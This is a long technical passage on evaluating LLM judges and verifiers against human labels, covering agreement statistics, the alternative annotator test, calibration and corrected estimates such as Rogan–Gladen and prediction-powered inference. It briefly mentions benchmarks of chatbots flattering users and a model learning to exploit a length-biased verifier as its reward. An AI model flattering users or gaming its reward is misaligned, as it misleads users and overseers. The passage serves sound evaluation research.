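Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 judges on MT-Bench had a raw agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was 39 percentage points on MT-Bench and only 10 on RewardBench. Balanced labels would narrow the gap, although the paper gives them as its cause. Two equally common verdicts would give a chance agreement of 0.50, whereas the best judge's figures imply about 0.69.

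When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be negative even though the raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which deals with legal texts, reports ratings of summary form that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, with a kappa of −0.11. For example, if two raters each give 90 of 100 summaries a 5 and the other 10 a 4, but no summary gets a 4 from both, they agree on 80 summaries. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

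Some researchers switch to other statistics in this situation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for its deliberately skewed label sets. It reports raw agreement instead, along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two variants of kappa that estimate chance agreement differently. For the invented raters, PABAK is 0.60 and AC1 is 0.76. Both are much higher than the kappa of −0.11, even though the raters never agreed on which summary deserved a 4. If the flawed summaries are the ones that matter, labelling more of them is a better remedy than switching statistics.

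### Graded scores, several readers and rankings

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here o is the observed share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, e is the share expected by chance, and w is the weight given to the disagreement. With linear weights, w is the distance between the two scores. Quadratic weights square that distance, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

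*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters, even if each labelled only some of the items. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement between labels paired at random from the whole pool. For the running example, alpha is just under 0.60, almost the same as kappa. But a single alpha for three readers and a verifier measures agreement across the whole panel, so close agreement among the readers can hide a poor verifier.

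*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the scores. It is 1 if the verifier ranks the summaries exactly as the readers do, and −1 if it reverses their order. A verifier that gives every summary one point more than the readers has a perfect rank correlation and never agrees with them. That leniency is harmless when the verifier only picks the best candidate, but it lets bad work through when the verifier accepts or rejects. (A correlation across many papers also doesn't show how well the verifier ranks several summaries of one paper, which needs a separate test.)

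| Statistic | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the verifier and a reader give the same verdict? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do they agree beyond chance, given this mix of verdicts? |
| Weighted kappa | The same for graded scores, with large differences counting more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How closely does a group of raters agree, even with missing labels? |
| Rank correlation | Do the verifier and the readers put the candidates in the same order? |

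### Comparing the verifier with another reader

How much agreement is enough on any of these statistics depends on how closely people agree with each other. Suppose each reader is right about 85% of summaries, and their mistakes are independent. Two readers will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of summaries. Even a perfect verifier would match each reader only 85% of the time, and one that matched each reader 80% of the time would be correct on about 93% of summaries. Raw agreement of 80% would be excellent on this task, but mediocre on one where readers agree 95% of the time.

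*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. Its benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or posing as human. Six people labelled 90 chatbot responses, with two people labelling each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and the people, and 0.76 between the people themselves. With so few responses, the gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This would be less reassuring if the judge and the people tended to miss the same things.

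### Kappa above 0.6 as proof of reliability

Many researchers skip this comparison and quote a fixed threshold. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) calls a kappa of at least 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes in a footnote that many texts require 0.80. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

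The verifier in the running example reaches 0.60 on a balanced set, but the same verifier scores well below 0.60 when 30% of the summaries are acceptable. Even on the balanced set, 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.71.

Two verifiers with the same kappa can also make very different mistakes. Suppose a stricter verifier accepted 70 of the 100 acceptable summaries and 10 of the 100 unacceptable ones. It would agree with the readers on 160 summaries and have a kappa of 0.60, like the original, but it would accept a third as many unacceptable summaries.

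In a second study, Huang and colleagues collected labels for 20 responses on each of nine kinds of behaviour. For tactics that prolong a conversation, the judge's kappa with people was 0.66, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.90. For artificially human-sounding speech, the judge's kappa with people was 0.65, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.47. Both results pass the threshold, although the judge did much worse than a person on the first behaviour and at least as well as a person on the second.

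Whether a kappa falls above or below 0.6 is weak evidence on its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts. One study it includes had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which is not meaningfully different from 0.61.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test, the *alt-test*. It asks whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. With three readers and 100 summaries, it works as follows:

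1. Set aside one reader, say Anna. For each summary, find the share of the other two readers who agree with the verifier, and the share who agree with Anna.
2. Count the summaries on which the verifier does at least as well as Anna, and those on which Anna does at least as well as the verifier. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the verifier's share is greater than Anna's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of using a model.
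4. Repeat this with each of the other readers set aside, and correct for having run several tests.
5. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of the readers.

Suppose the verifier and Anna tie on 80 summaries, the verifier does better on 8 and Anna on 12. The verifier's share is 0.88 and Anna's is 0.92, a difference of 0.04 in Anna's favour. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.20}{0.448/\sqrt{100}} \approx -3.6$$

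where d̄ is the difference, s is its standard deviation across summaries, and ε is 0.20. The p-value is about 0.0003, so the verifier wins against Anna. With ε at 0.10, t is only −1.3 and p is about 0.09, so the same verifier would not win.

Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on ε. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none did with ε below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing more expensive labels saves more money. A team that reports a pass should also report ε, and should choose it according to how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

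The test also assumes that the remaining annotators' labels are a good approximation of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by this measure, always predicts the majority vote, so a verifier would score worse for detecting a flaw that most annotators had missed. Weak annotators are easier to match, and the researchers ask users to report how well their annotators agree. Each annotator should label at least 30 items. In most cases, 50 to 100 items were enough with the larger margin and 100 to 150 with the smaller one.

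The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With some form of prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. On SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four examples with human scores. Asking for an explanation before the verdict made results worse in 45% of cases, in line with the mixed results Feng and colleagues found.

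The SummEval results also showed a weakness in the test. The experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A small Mistral model gave it about as often and passed the test on that quality, while the other models gave it about 30% of the time and failed. Yet across all four qualities, the Mistral model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. The researchers suggest giving rare labels more weight.

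#### When different people label different items

The alt-test compares the verifier with particular people, so each of them has to label many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three labels each, replaces one label per item with the verifier's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The verifier passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of these samples. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and alpha may fall to about 0.56 after the replacement.

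Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. The models included recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even a strong model may not match people on a new task. On one dataset, the human alpha was 0.90, but the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on a set of images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass if the human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

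### The human-likeness test in *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) also compares models with people, but uses the spread of human agreement as the margin. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers.

A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models achieved this. The researchers then calculated each model's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the kappas between the experts:

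$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average kappa of the three pairs of experts, which was 0.801, and σ is the standard deviation across the pairs. The researchers call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They placed 23 models in the first group and four in the second. The other nine had passed the correlation test but agreed too little with the experts, with z-scores below −1. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.818 and a z-score of −1.55.

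The weak point is σ, which comes from only three numbers. The test is easier to pass when the kappas between pairs of experts vary more. If the three pairs had kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a model at 0.78 would get a z-score of −2.4 and fail. With kappas of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a model at 0.73 would get −0.9 and pass. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average near 0.78 instead of 0.801.

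Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about. Either is possible, because in the earlier example, where readers are right 85% of the time, a perfect verifier would agree with each reader more often than the readers agree with each other, and so would a verifier that only predicted the majority view.

### A grader in use: HealthBench

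HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models respond to health questions. A grader model, GPT-4.1, checks whether each response meets criteria such as accuracy and completeness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

*MeditronFO* (2026) repeats the comparison with a different grader, Gemma 4 31B, on the labels OpenAI collected. Two to five physicians had judged whether each response met a criterion, giving 29,511 judgements in 3,671 conversations. The paper measures agreement with *macro F1*, which is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", that each balance missed cases against false alarms. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for physicians against their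 colleagues' labels.

By this measure Gemma did slightly better than a typical physician, but Gemma and GPT-4.1 can't be used interchangeably as graders. When Gemma graded answers from OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b, the total was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published using GPT-4.1. On the harder questions it was 11.6 points higher, and on a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on it was 6.4 points lower. A grader can agree with physicians on individual criteria and still shift a model's total by more than the gap between competing models. The physicians' labels cover only the agreed criteria, so they don't show how well either grader handles the rest.

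### What a good overall figure can hide

A judge may agree well with people overall but poorly on one criterion. In the second study by Huang and colleagues, the judge's overall kappa with people was 0.65, but for flattery it was 0.44, compared with 0.76 between people. Twenty responses is a small sample, but two other judges also fell far short on flattery, so the weakness is probably real. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested responses to users showing signs of psychosis, found a similar spread. Three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with human consensus, but 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria.

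A preference for length can hide in the same way. Suppose half the summaries in the running example are long and half are short:

| | Long | Short | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable summaries the verifier accepts | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Unacceptable summaries it accepts | 28 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 30 of 100 |

Raw agreement is still 0.80 and kappa is still 0.60, but the verifier accepts more than half of the bad long summaries. A model trained with this verifier as its reward would soon learn to write longer summaries.

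The human labels may themselves favour a particular length. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, in 67.4% of pairs, these predictors picked the answer that people preferred. On RewardBench, whose designers had tried to prevent a bias towards long answers, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A team should run a predictor like this on its own labels, because agreement that barely exceeds the predictor's is weak evidence that the verifier judges well.

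Verifiers that compare two candidates can also favour whichever comes first. Suppose a verifier picks the better summary in either order for 60 of 100 pairs, and picks the first one for the other 40. If the order is random, the verifier will be right about 80 times. Showing it every pair in both orders reveals that it is reliably right on only 60.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter count to both position and length. For position, a judge gets credit only if it chooses the better answer in both orders. For length, it must choose the better answer both before and after the researchers pad the worse one to twice its length. On 245 difficult pairs, the best and worst of seven judges differed by 71 percentage points for position and 74 for length.

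They also planted specific errors in answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall on the difficult pairs, at 89.7%, but was only 59.2% accurate on pairs where the worse answer left out an important qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall, at 80.5%, but better on omissions, at 70.5%. The researchers had selected these pairs because at least one judge got them wrong, which could distort the ranking. On a separate set built without looking at the judges' errors, the two judges best at spotting omissions were again among the three least accurate overall. Summaries can mislead readers through omission as easily as through false claims, so the judge with the best overall accuracy may be the wrong choice for evaluating them.

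### Changing the text and watching the score

Labels on existing work show whether a verifier's verdicts match people's, but not which features of the text those verdicts depend on. To test this, Chen and colleagues took scientific claims that fitted their evidence and made small changes that should affect the verdict, such as deleting "may" or extending a finding from one river basin to all basins. They also made changes that shouldn't affect it, such as reordering the clauses.

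A model wrote the edits, and three annotators judged their effects. The annotators saw 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators saw the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

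The test needs both relevant and irrelevant edits, because a judge that gives everything the same score would pass a test with only irrelevant edits, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit would pass one with only relevant edits. The researchers therefore had seven judges give graded scores, and set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

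On average, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, and changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

| Edit that should change the verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the finding | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
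| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

The judges detected a change more often when a claim was edited to cover more cases (38.3%) than when it was edited to sound more certain (26.2%), and this held for all seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the relevant edits. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and some used only a few different scores, which would hide slight changes in their assessment. Stronger verifiers may do considerably better. The researchers dropped the edits that padded a sentence because the annotators couldn't agree on whether padding changed its meaning, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the judges favor longer text.

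A team can run the same test on its own verifier. For example, the team could start with 50 summaries that both the readers and the verifier accepted, and make two edited copies of each. One copy has harmless rewording, and the other has a planted overstatement, such as "a year" in place of "twelve weeks". Readers confirm the effect of each edit without knowing which copy is which. Suppose the verifier accepts 48 of the reworded copies and 35 of the overstated ones. Its false-accept rate for this kind of error is then 70%, more than twice the 30% it had on the original labelled set, where many of the bad summaries had cruder flaws.

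## Correcting the scores with human labels

A team that has compared its verifier's scores with human labels can use the same labels to correct the scores. It needs one correction to estimate how likely a single summary is to be acceptable, and another to estimate what share of a batch is acceptable.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose the verifier in the running example scores each summary from 0 to 1 and accepts those above 0.5. The team sorts its 200 labelled summaries into four groups, or bins, by score:

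| Average score in bin | Summaries | Acceptable to readers | Share acceptable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 85% |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of acceptable summaries in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores were accurate probabilities, all four points would lie on the diagonal. Here the points for the three higher bins fall below it, so the verifier's scores overstate the chance that those summaries are acceptable.

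For the expected calibration error, the team weights each bin's gap by the number of summaries in it:

$$\frac{60 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.20 + 40 \times 0.15 + 80 \times 0.10}{200} = 0.105$$

This figure depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lowest bins would lower it to 0.075, because the scores are too low in one and too high in the other, and the gaps mostly cancel out.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for an acceptable summary and 0 for an unacceptable one:

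$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the human label (1 for acceptable, 0 for not), so lower is better. For a summary scored 0.95, the squared difference is almost zero if the summary is acceptable and 0.90 if it isn't. If every summary had its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.157. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score also gets worse when the verifier's scores don't separate good summaries from bad. Scoring all 200 summaries at 0.5 would give 0.25.

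### Logistic and isotonic correction

*Logistic correction*, or Platt scaling, passes the score through an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{probability} = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Reward models use the same function σ to compare two scores. The team chooses a and b to fit the labels as closely as possible. For the table above, the best values are about 4.5 and −2.75, which turn the four average scores into 0.07, 0.28, 0.60 and 0.82. The calibration error falls from 0.105 to 0.037, but a fair test would use held-out labels.

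*Isotonic correction* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being acceptable. It replaces each score with the observed share that was acceptable at that score, and averages neighbouring groups whose shares are out of order. For example, if two groups were equally large, and 30% of the lower-scoring group were acceptable but only 26% of the higher-scoring one, both would get 28%. The shares in the table already rise with the score, so isotonic correction would leave them at 10%, 20%, 55% and 85%.

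Both corrections change the cut-off score. A team that wants at least an 80% chance that a summary is acceptable might have set its cut-off at 0.80, but the logistic curve reaches 80% only at a score of 0.92.

Neither correction changes the order of the candidates, apart from the ties that isotonic correction can create. If a correction lowers the score of one summary of a paper from 0.95 to 0.82 and another from 0.70 to 0.60, the first still ranks higher. This kind of correction therefore can't improve best-of-N. To reorder candidates, a correction has to use something besides the score, for example by fitting separate curves for long and short summaries.

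The corrected probabilities also depend on the mix of summaries. Half of the labelled set is acceptable. In a batch where only 30% are, the share of acceptable summaries in the top bin would be 71% instead of 85%, even if the verifier treated each kind of summary exactly as before:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.68}{0.30 \times 0.68 + 0.70 \times 0.12} = 0.71$$

### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

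A model's written score may not fully reflect how uncertain the model was. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of that uncertainty in the model's internal calculations. Their judge models compared two responses and wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The researchers recorded the numbers inside the network at the last token and trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the verdict was right. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score.

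The researchers compared the probe with two common alternatives: asking the judge how confident it is, and running the judge ten times and counting how often it reaches the most common verdict. The table gives the expected calibration error for one judge, Llama 70B. PPE Correctness comes from the collection they used to train the probe, which did not include the other two sets.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten repeated verdicts | Probe |
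|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe needs only one run, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as repeating the verdict. It did worse on RewardBench, which is easier. According to the researchers, judges are nearly always right there, so their usual overconfidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe is too cautious. A low calibration error on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's confidence will match its accuracy on hard ones.

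A probe requires access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial models. It also needs plenty of labels. Radharapu and colleagues used a collection of about 23,000 labelled pairs, far more than most teams could collect for paper summaries.

### How complicated a correction can be

With few labels, a simple correction usually works better than a flexible one. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studies this for panels of up to seven judges. The most flexible correction is a table that gives the share of acceptable items for every combination of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations, many of which rarely appear in a small labelled set. The simpler corrections combine the verdicts into one number, for example by averaging them and applying isotonic correction.

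The researchers tested both approaches on four datasets, including SummEval, with 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simple corrections had the lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, but many of the margins were small. On SummEval with 800 labels, for example, the errors were 0.044 and 0.045.

The table did best when the researchers made labels that depended on the exact combination of six verdicts. With 16 labels, 77% of new items had a combination that did not appear among the labeled items. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. A flexible correction is therefore worth trying when the pattern is complicated and there are enough labels to learn it.

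As a starting point, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to select judges, half to fit the correction and a quarter to choose between corrections. A team with a single verifier doesn't need the first quarter, but it can still have too few labels to fit a correction reliably. In the table above, only four of the 20 summaries in the second bin are acceptable, so the 95% confidence interval for the acceptable share runs from 8% to 42%. The logistic curve uses all 200 labels to estimate just two parameters.

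### The share of acceptable summaries in a batch

At the start of the running example, the verifier accepted 48% of a new, unlabelled batch. To work out how many of those summaries are really acceptable, write θ for the true share, q₁ for the true-accept rate (0.90) and q₀ for the specificity (0.70). The verifier accepts a share q₁ of the acceptable summaries and a share 1 − q₀ of the rest, so the accepted share p is

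$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.48 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.30$$

Only 30% of the batch is acceptable. We can check this with 100 summaries, 30 of them acceptable. The verifier accepts 27 of those 30 and 21 of the other 70, for a total of 48. The correction doesn't identify which 27 of the 48 accepted summaries are acceptable.

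Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for model judges and illustrate it with the same error rates. With these rates, the accepted share is too high whenever fewer than 75% of the summaries are acceptable, and too low above that:

| Truly acceptable | Accepted by the verifier |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

Raw acceptance also understates differences. If one summarising model is truly 10 points better than another, the accepted share rises by only 6 points.

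The method extends to graded scores, but the team must then estimate how often the verifier gives each grade to work that deserves a different one. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades and a judge that favoured the middle grades. On average, the judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. Six grades require 30 separate rates, so rare grades may have too few labels to estimate them well.

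### How precise the corrected share is

The estimate of 30% relies on error rates that are themselves estimates. Write J for q₀ + q₁ − 1, which equals the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate. Statisticians call it *Youden's J*, and here it is 0.60. A small error in p changes the estimate by 1/J times as much, an error in q₀ by (1 − θ)/J, and an error in q₁ by θ/J. Squaring these factors and adding up the variances gives

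$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where n is the number of unlabelled summaries, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled summaries that are unacceptable and acceptable.

With an unlimited number of verifier verdicts, the first term disappears. With 100 labels of each kind, the other two terms are 0.00103 and 0.00008. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.056, so the 95% interval is about 11 points either way, from 19% to 41%. With only 1,000 verdicts, it would be 12 points either way, so running the verifier on more summaries barely narrows the interval. Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted formula that works better for small samples. In their simulations with 200 labels, the intervals contained the true share about 95%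 of the time. Intervals calculated from raw acceptance almost never did, except where the raw share was close to the true one.

#### Dividing the labels between good and bad summaries

Over 90% of the uncertainty in this example comes from the false-accept rate. Most of the batch is unacceptable, so an error in that rate matters more. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. The team first labels a small pilot set, such as ten summaries of each kind, to get rough error rates. It then divides the remaining labels so that

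$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

In the running example, the ratio is 1.08 × √3, or about 1.9, so about 130 of 200 labels should go to unacceptable summaries and 70 to acceptable ones. This narrows the interval from ±10.9 to ±9.8 points. The rule assumes that the verifier is nearly always right. Minimising the variance formula directly would give a split of 156 and 44 and an interval of ±9.5 points.

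#### When labels alone are better

The team could also ignore the verifier, have readers label 200 random summaries from the batch, and report the share they accept. The interval would be only about 6 points either way, so for this one batch, using the labels directly gives a more precise answer than using them to correct the verifier.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better. A verifier that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable summaries must judge at least 85% of each correctly, even in the most favourable case, where half the batch is acceptable. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

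The correction also lets a team label 200 summaries once and apply the error rates to every later batch. This only works if those rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same idea as Kim's two-stage design, correcting the verifier's accepted share by its average difference from the human verdicts in a labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - v_j)$$

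Here y is the readers' verdict and v is the verifier's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Suppose readers label 200 random summaries from the batch. They accept 60 and the verifier accepts 96, so the average of y − v is −0.18. Subtracting 18 points from the verifier's 48% acceptance rate on the whole batch gives a corrected rate of 30%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the readers' accepted share, ȳ, and moves it only part of the way towards what the verifier suggests:

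$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(p - \bar v)$$

If the verifier accepts a larger share of the batch than of the labelled sample (v̄), the sample was probably a little worse than the batch, so the estimate should rise. The weight λ sets the size of this correction. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the verifier. For the running example, the best weight is about 0.5.

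Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the labelled summaries are a random sample of the batch and the judge makes any errors. For accept-or-reject verdicts, they show that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Their formulas give these intervals for the running example, with 200 random labels and unlimited verifier verdicts:

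| Method | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.6 |
| Human labels alone | 6.4 |
| PPI | 6.3 |
| PPI++ | 5.3 |

The gap is larger with a weaker judge and fewer labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena. They labelled a random 10% of each set, which was under 50 comparisons, and used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, wide enough to include most possible shares.

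### When the new batch differs from the labelled set

Researchers disagree about which method to use when the labels don't come from the batch. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because teams often reuse an older labelled set with a different mix of good and bad work. In the running example's labelled set, the verifier accepts 60% and the readers accept 50%. PPI would subtract this 10-point difference from the batch's 48% and give 38%, when the true share is 30%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 30%, because the two error rates don't depend on the mix.

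*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares Rogan–Gladen with a new method it proposes, which converts judge scores into expected human ratings. About 51% of the test items were positive. When the share of positives in the labelled set varied from 30% to 70%, the new method was off by as much as 14 points in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point. When the labelled set and the test set matched, the new method was much more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

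However, a batch can also differ in ways that change the error rates, and then neither method is reliable. The verifier that favoured long summaries, for example, accepted 96% of the acceptable long ones and 56% of the unacceptable long ones. If a new batch contains only long summaries and 30% are acceptable, the verifier accepts 68% of the batch. Rogan–Gladen with the overall error rates then gives (0.68 − 0.30)/0.60, or 63%, more than double the true share, and PPI with the old labels gives 58%.

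Using the error rates for long summaries corrects the estimate in this example to (0.68 − 0.56)/(0.96 − 0.56) = 0.30. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as long and short responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also proposes an estimator that allows a judge's error rates to vary between groups. But a team can only do this for differences it has thought of, and it needs human labels for each group.

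For a batch that matters, the safest choice is to label a random sample from it and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is better when the team can't label each new batch and has good reason to think only the mix has changed. A new summarising model or a new kind of paper would be a reason to doubt that.

### Weak verifiers

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimate becomes unstable when a verifier barely distinguishes good work from bad. If J is 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure. PPI++ works better with weak verifiers because the best weight for their scores shrinks towards zero along with J, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

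The corrected figure can fall below 0% or above 100%. With the running example's error rates, if the verifier accepts 25% of the summaries in a batch, the estimate is −8%. Evaluators usually report zero in such cases, but a clearly negative result also suggests that the error rates may not apply to that batch.

### Sharing one correction between two models

Teams often use a verifier to decide which of two models writes better summaries. One model's mistakes may be harder for the verifier to detect, so error rates measured on one model's summaries may not hold for the other's. Measuring them on only one model's summaries halves the labelling but would miss this difference.

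Suppose the error rates in the running example came from model B. Model A writes more fluently, and the verifier accepts 40% of its unacceptable summaries instead of 30%. If 30% of A's summaries are acceptable, the verifier accepts 55% of them, and the correction based on B gives (0.55 − 0.30)/0.60, or 42%. A difference of 10 points in one error rate has become an error of 12 points in A's result, which could easily reverse the ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty* gives the general formula for the error:

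$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

where Δ stands for the rate on model A minus the rate on model B.

The paper also demonstrates the problem on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark where the true accuracies are known. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing their final answers, and decided whether it led to the right one. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

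| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

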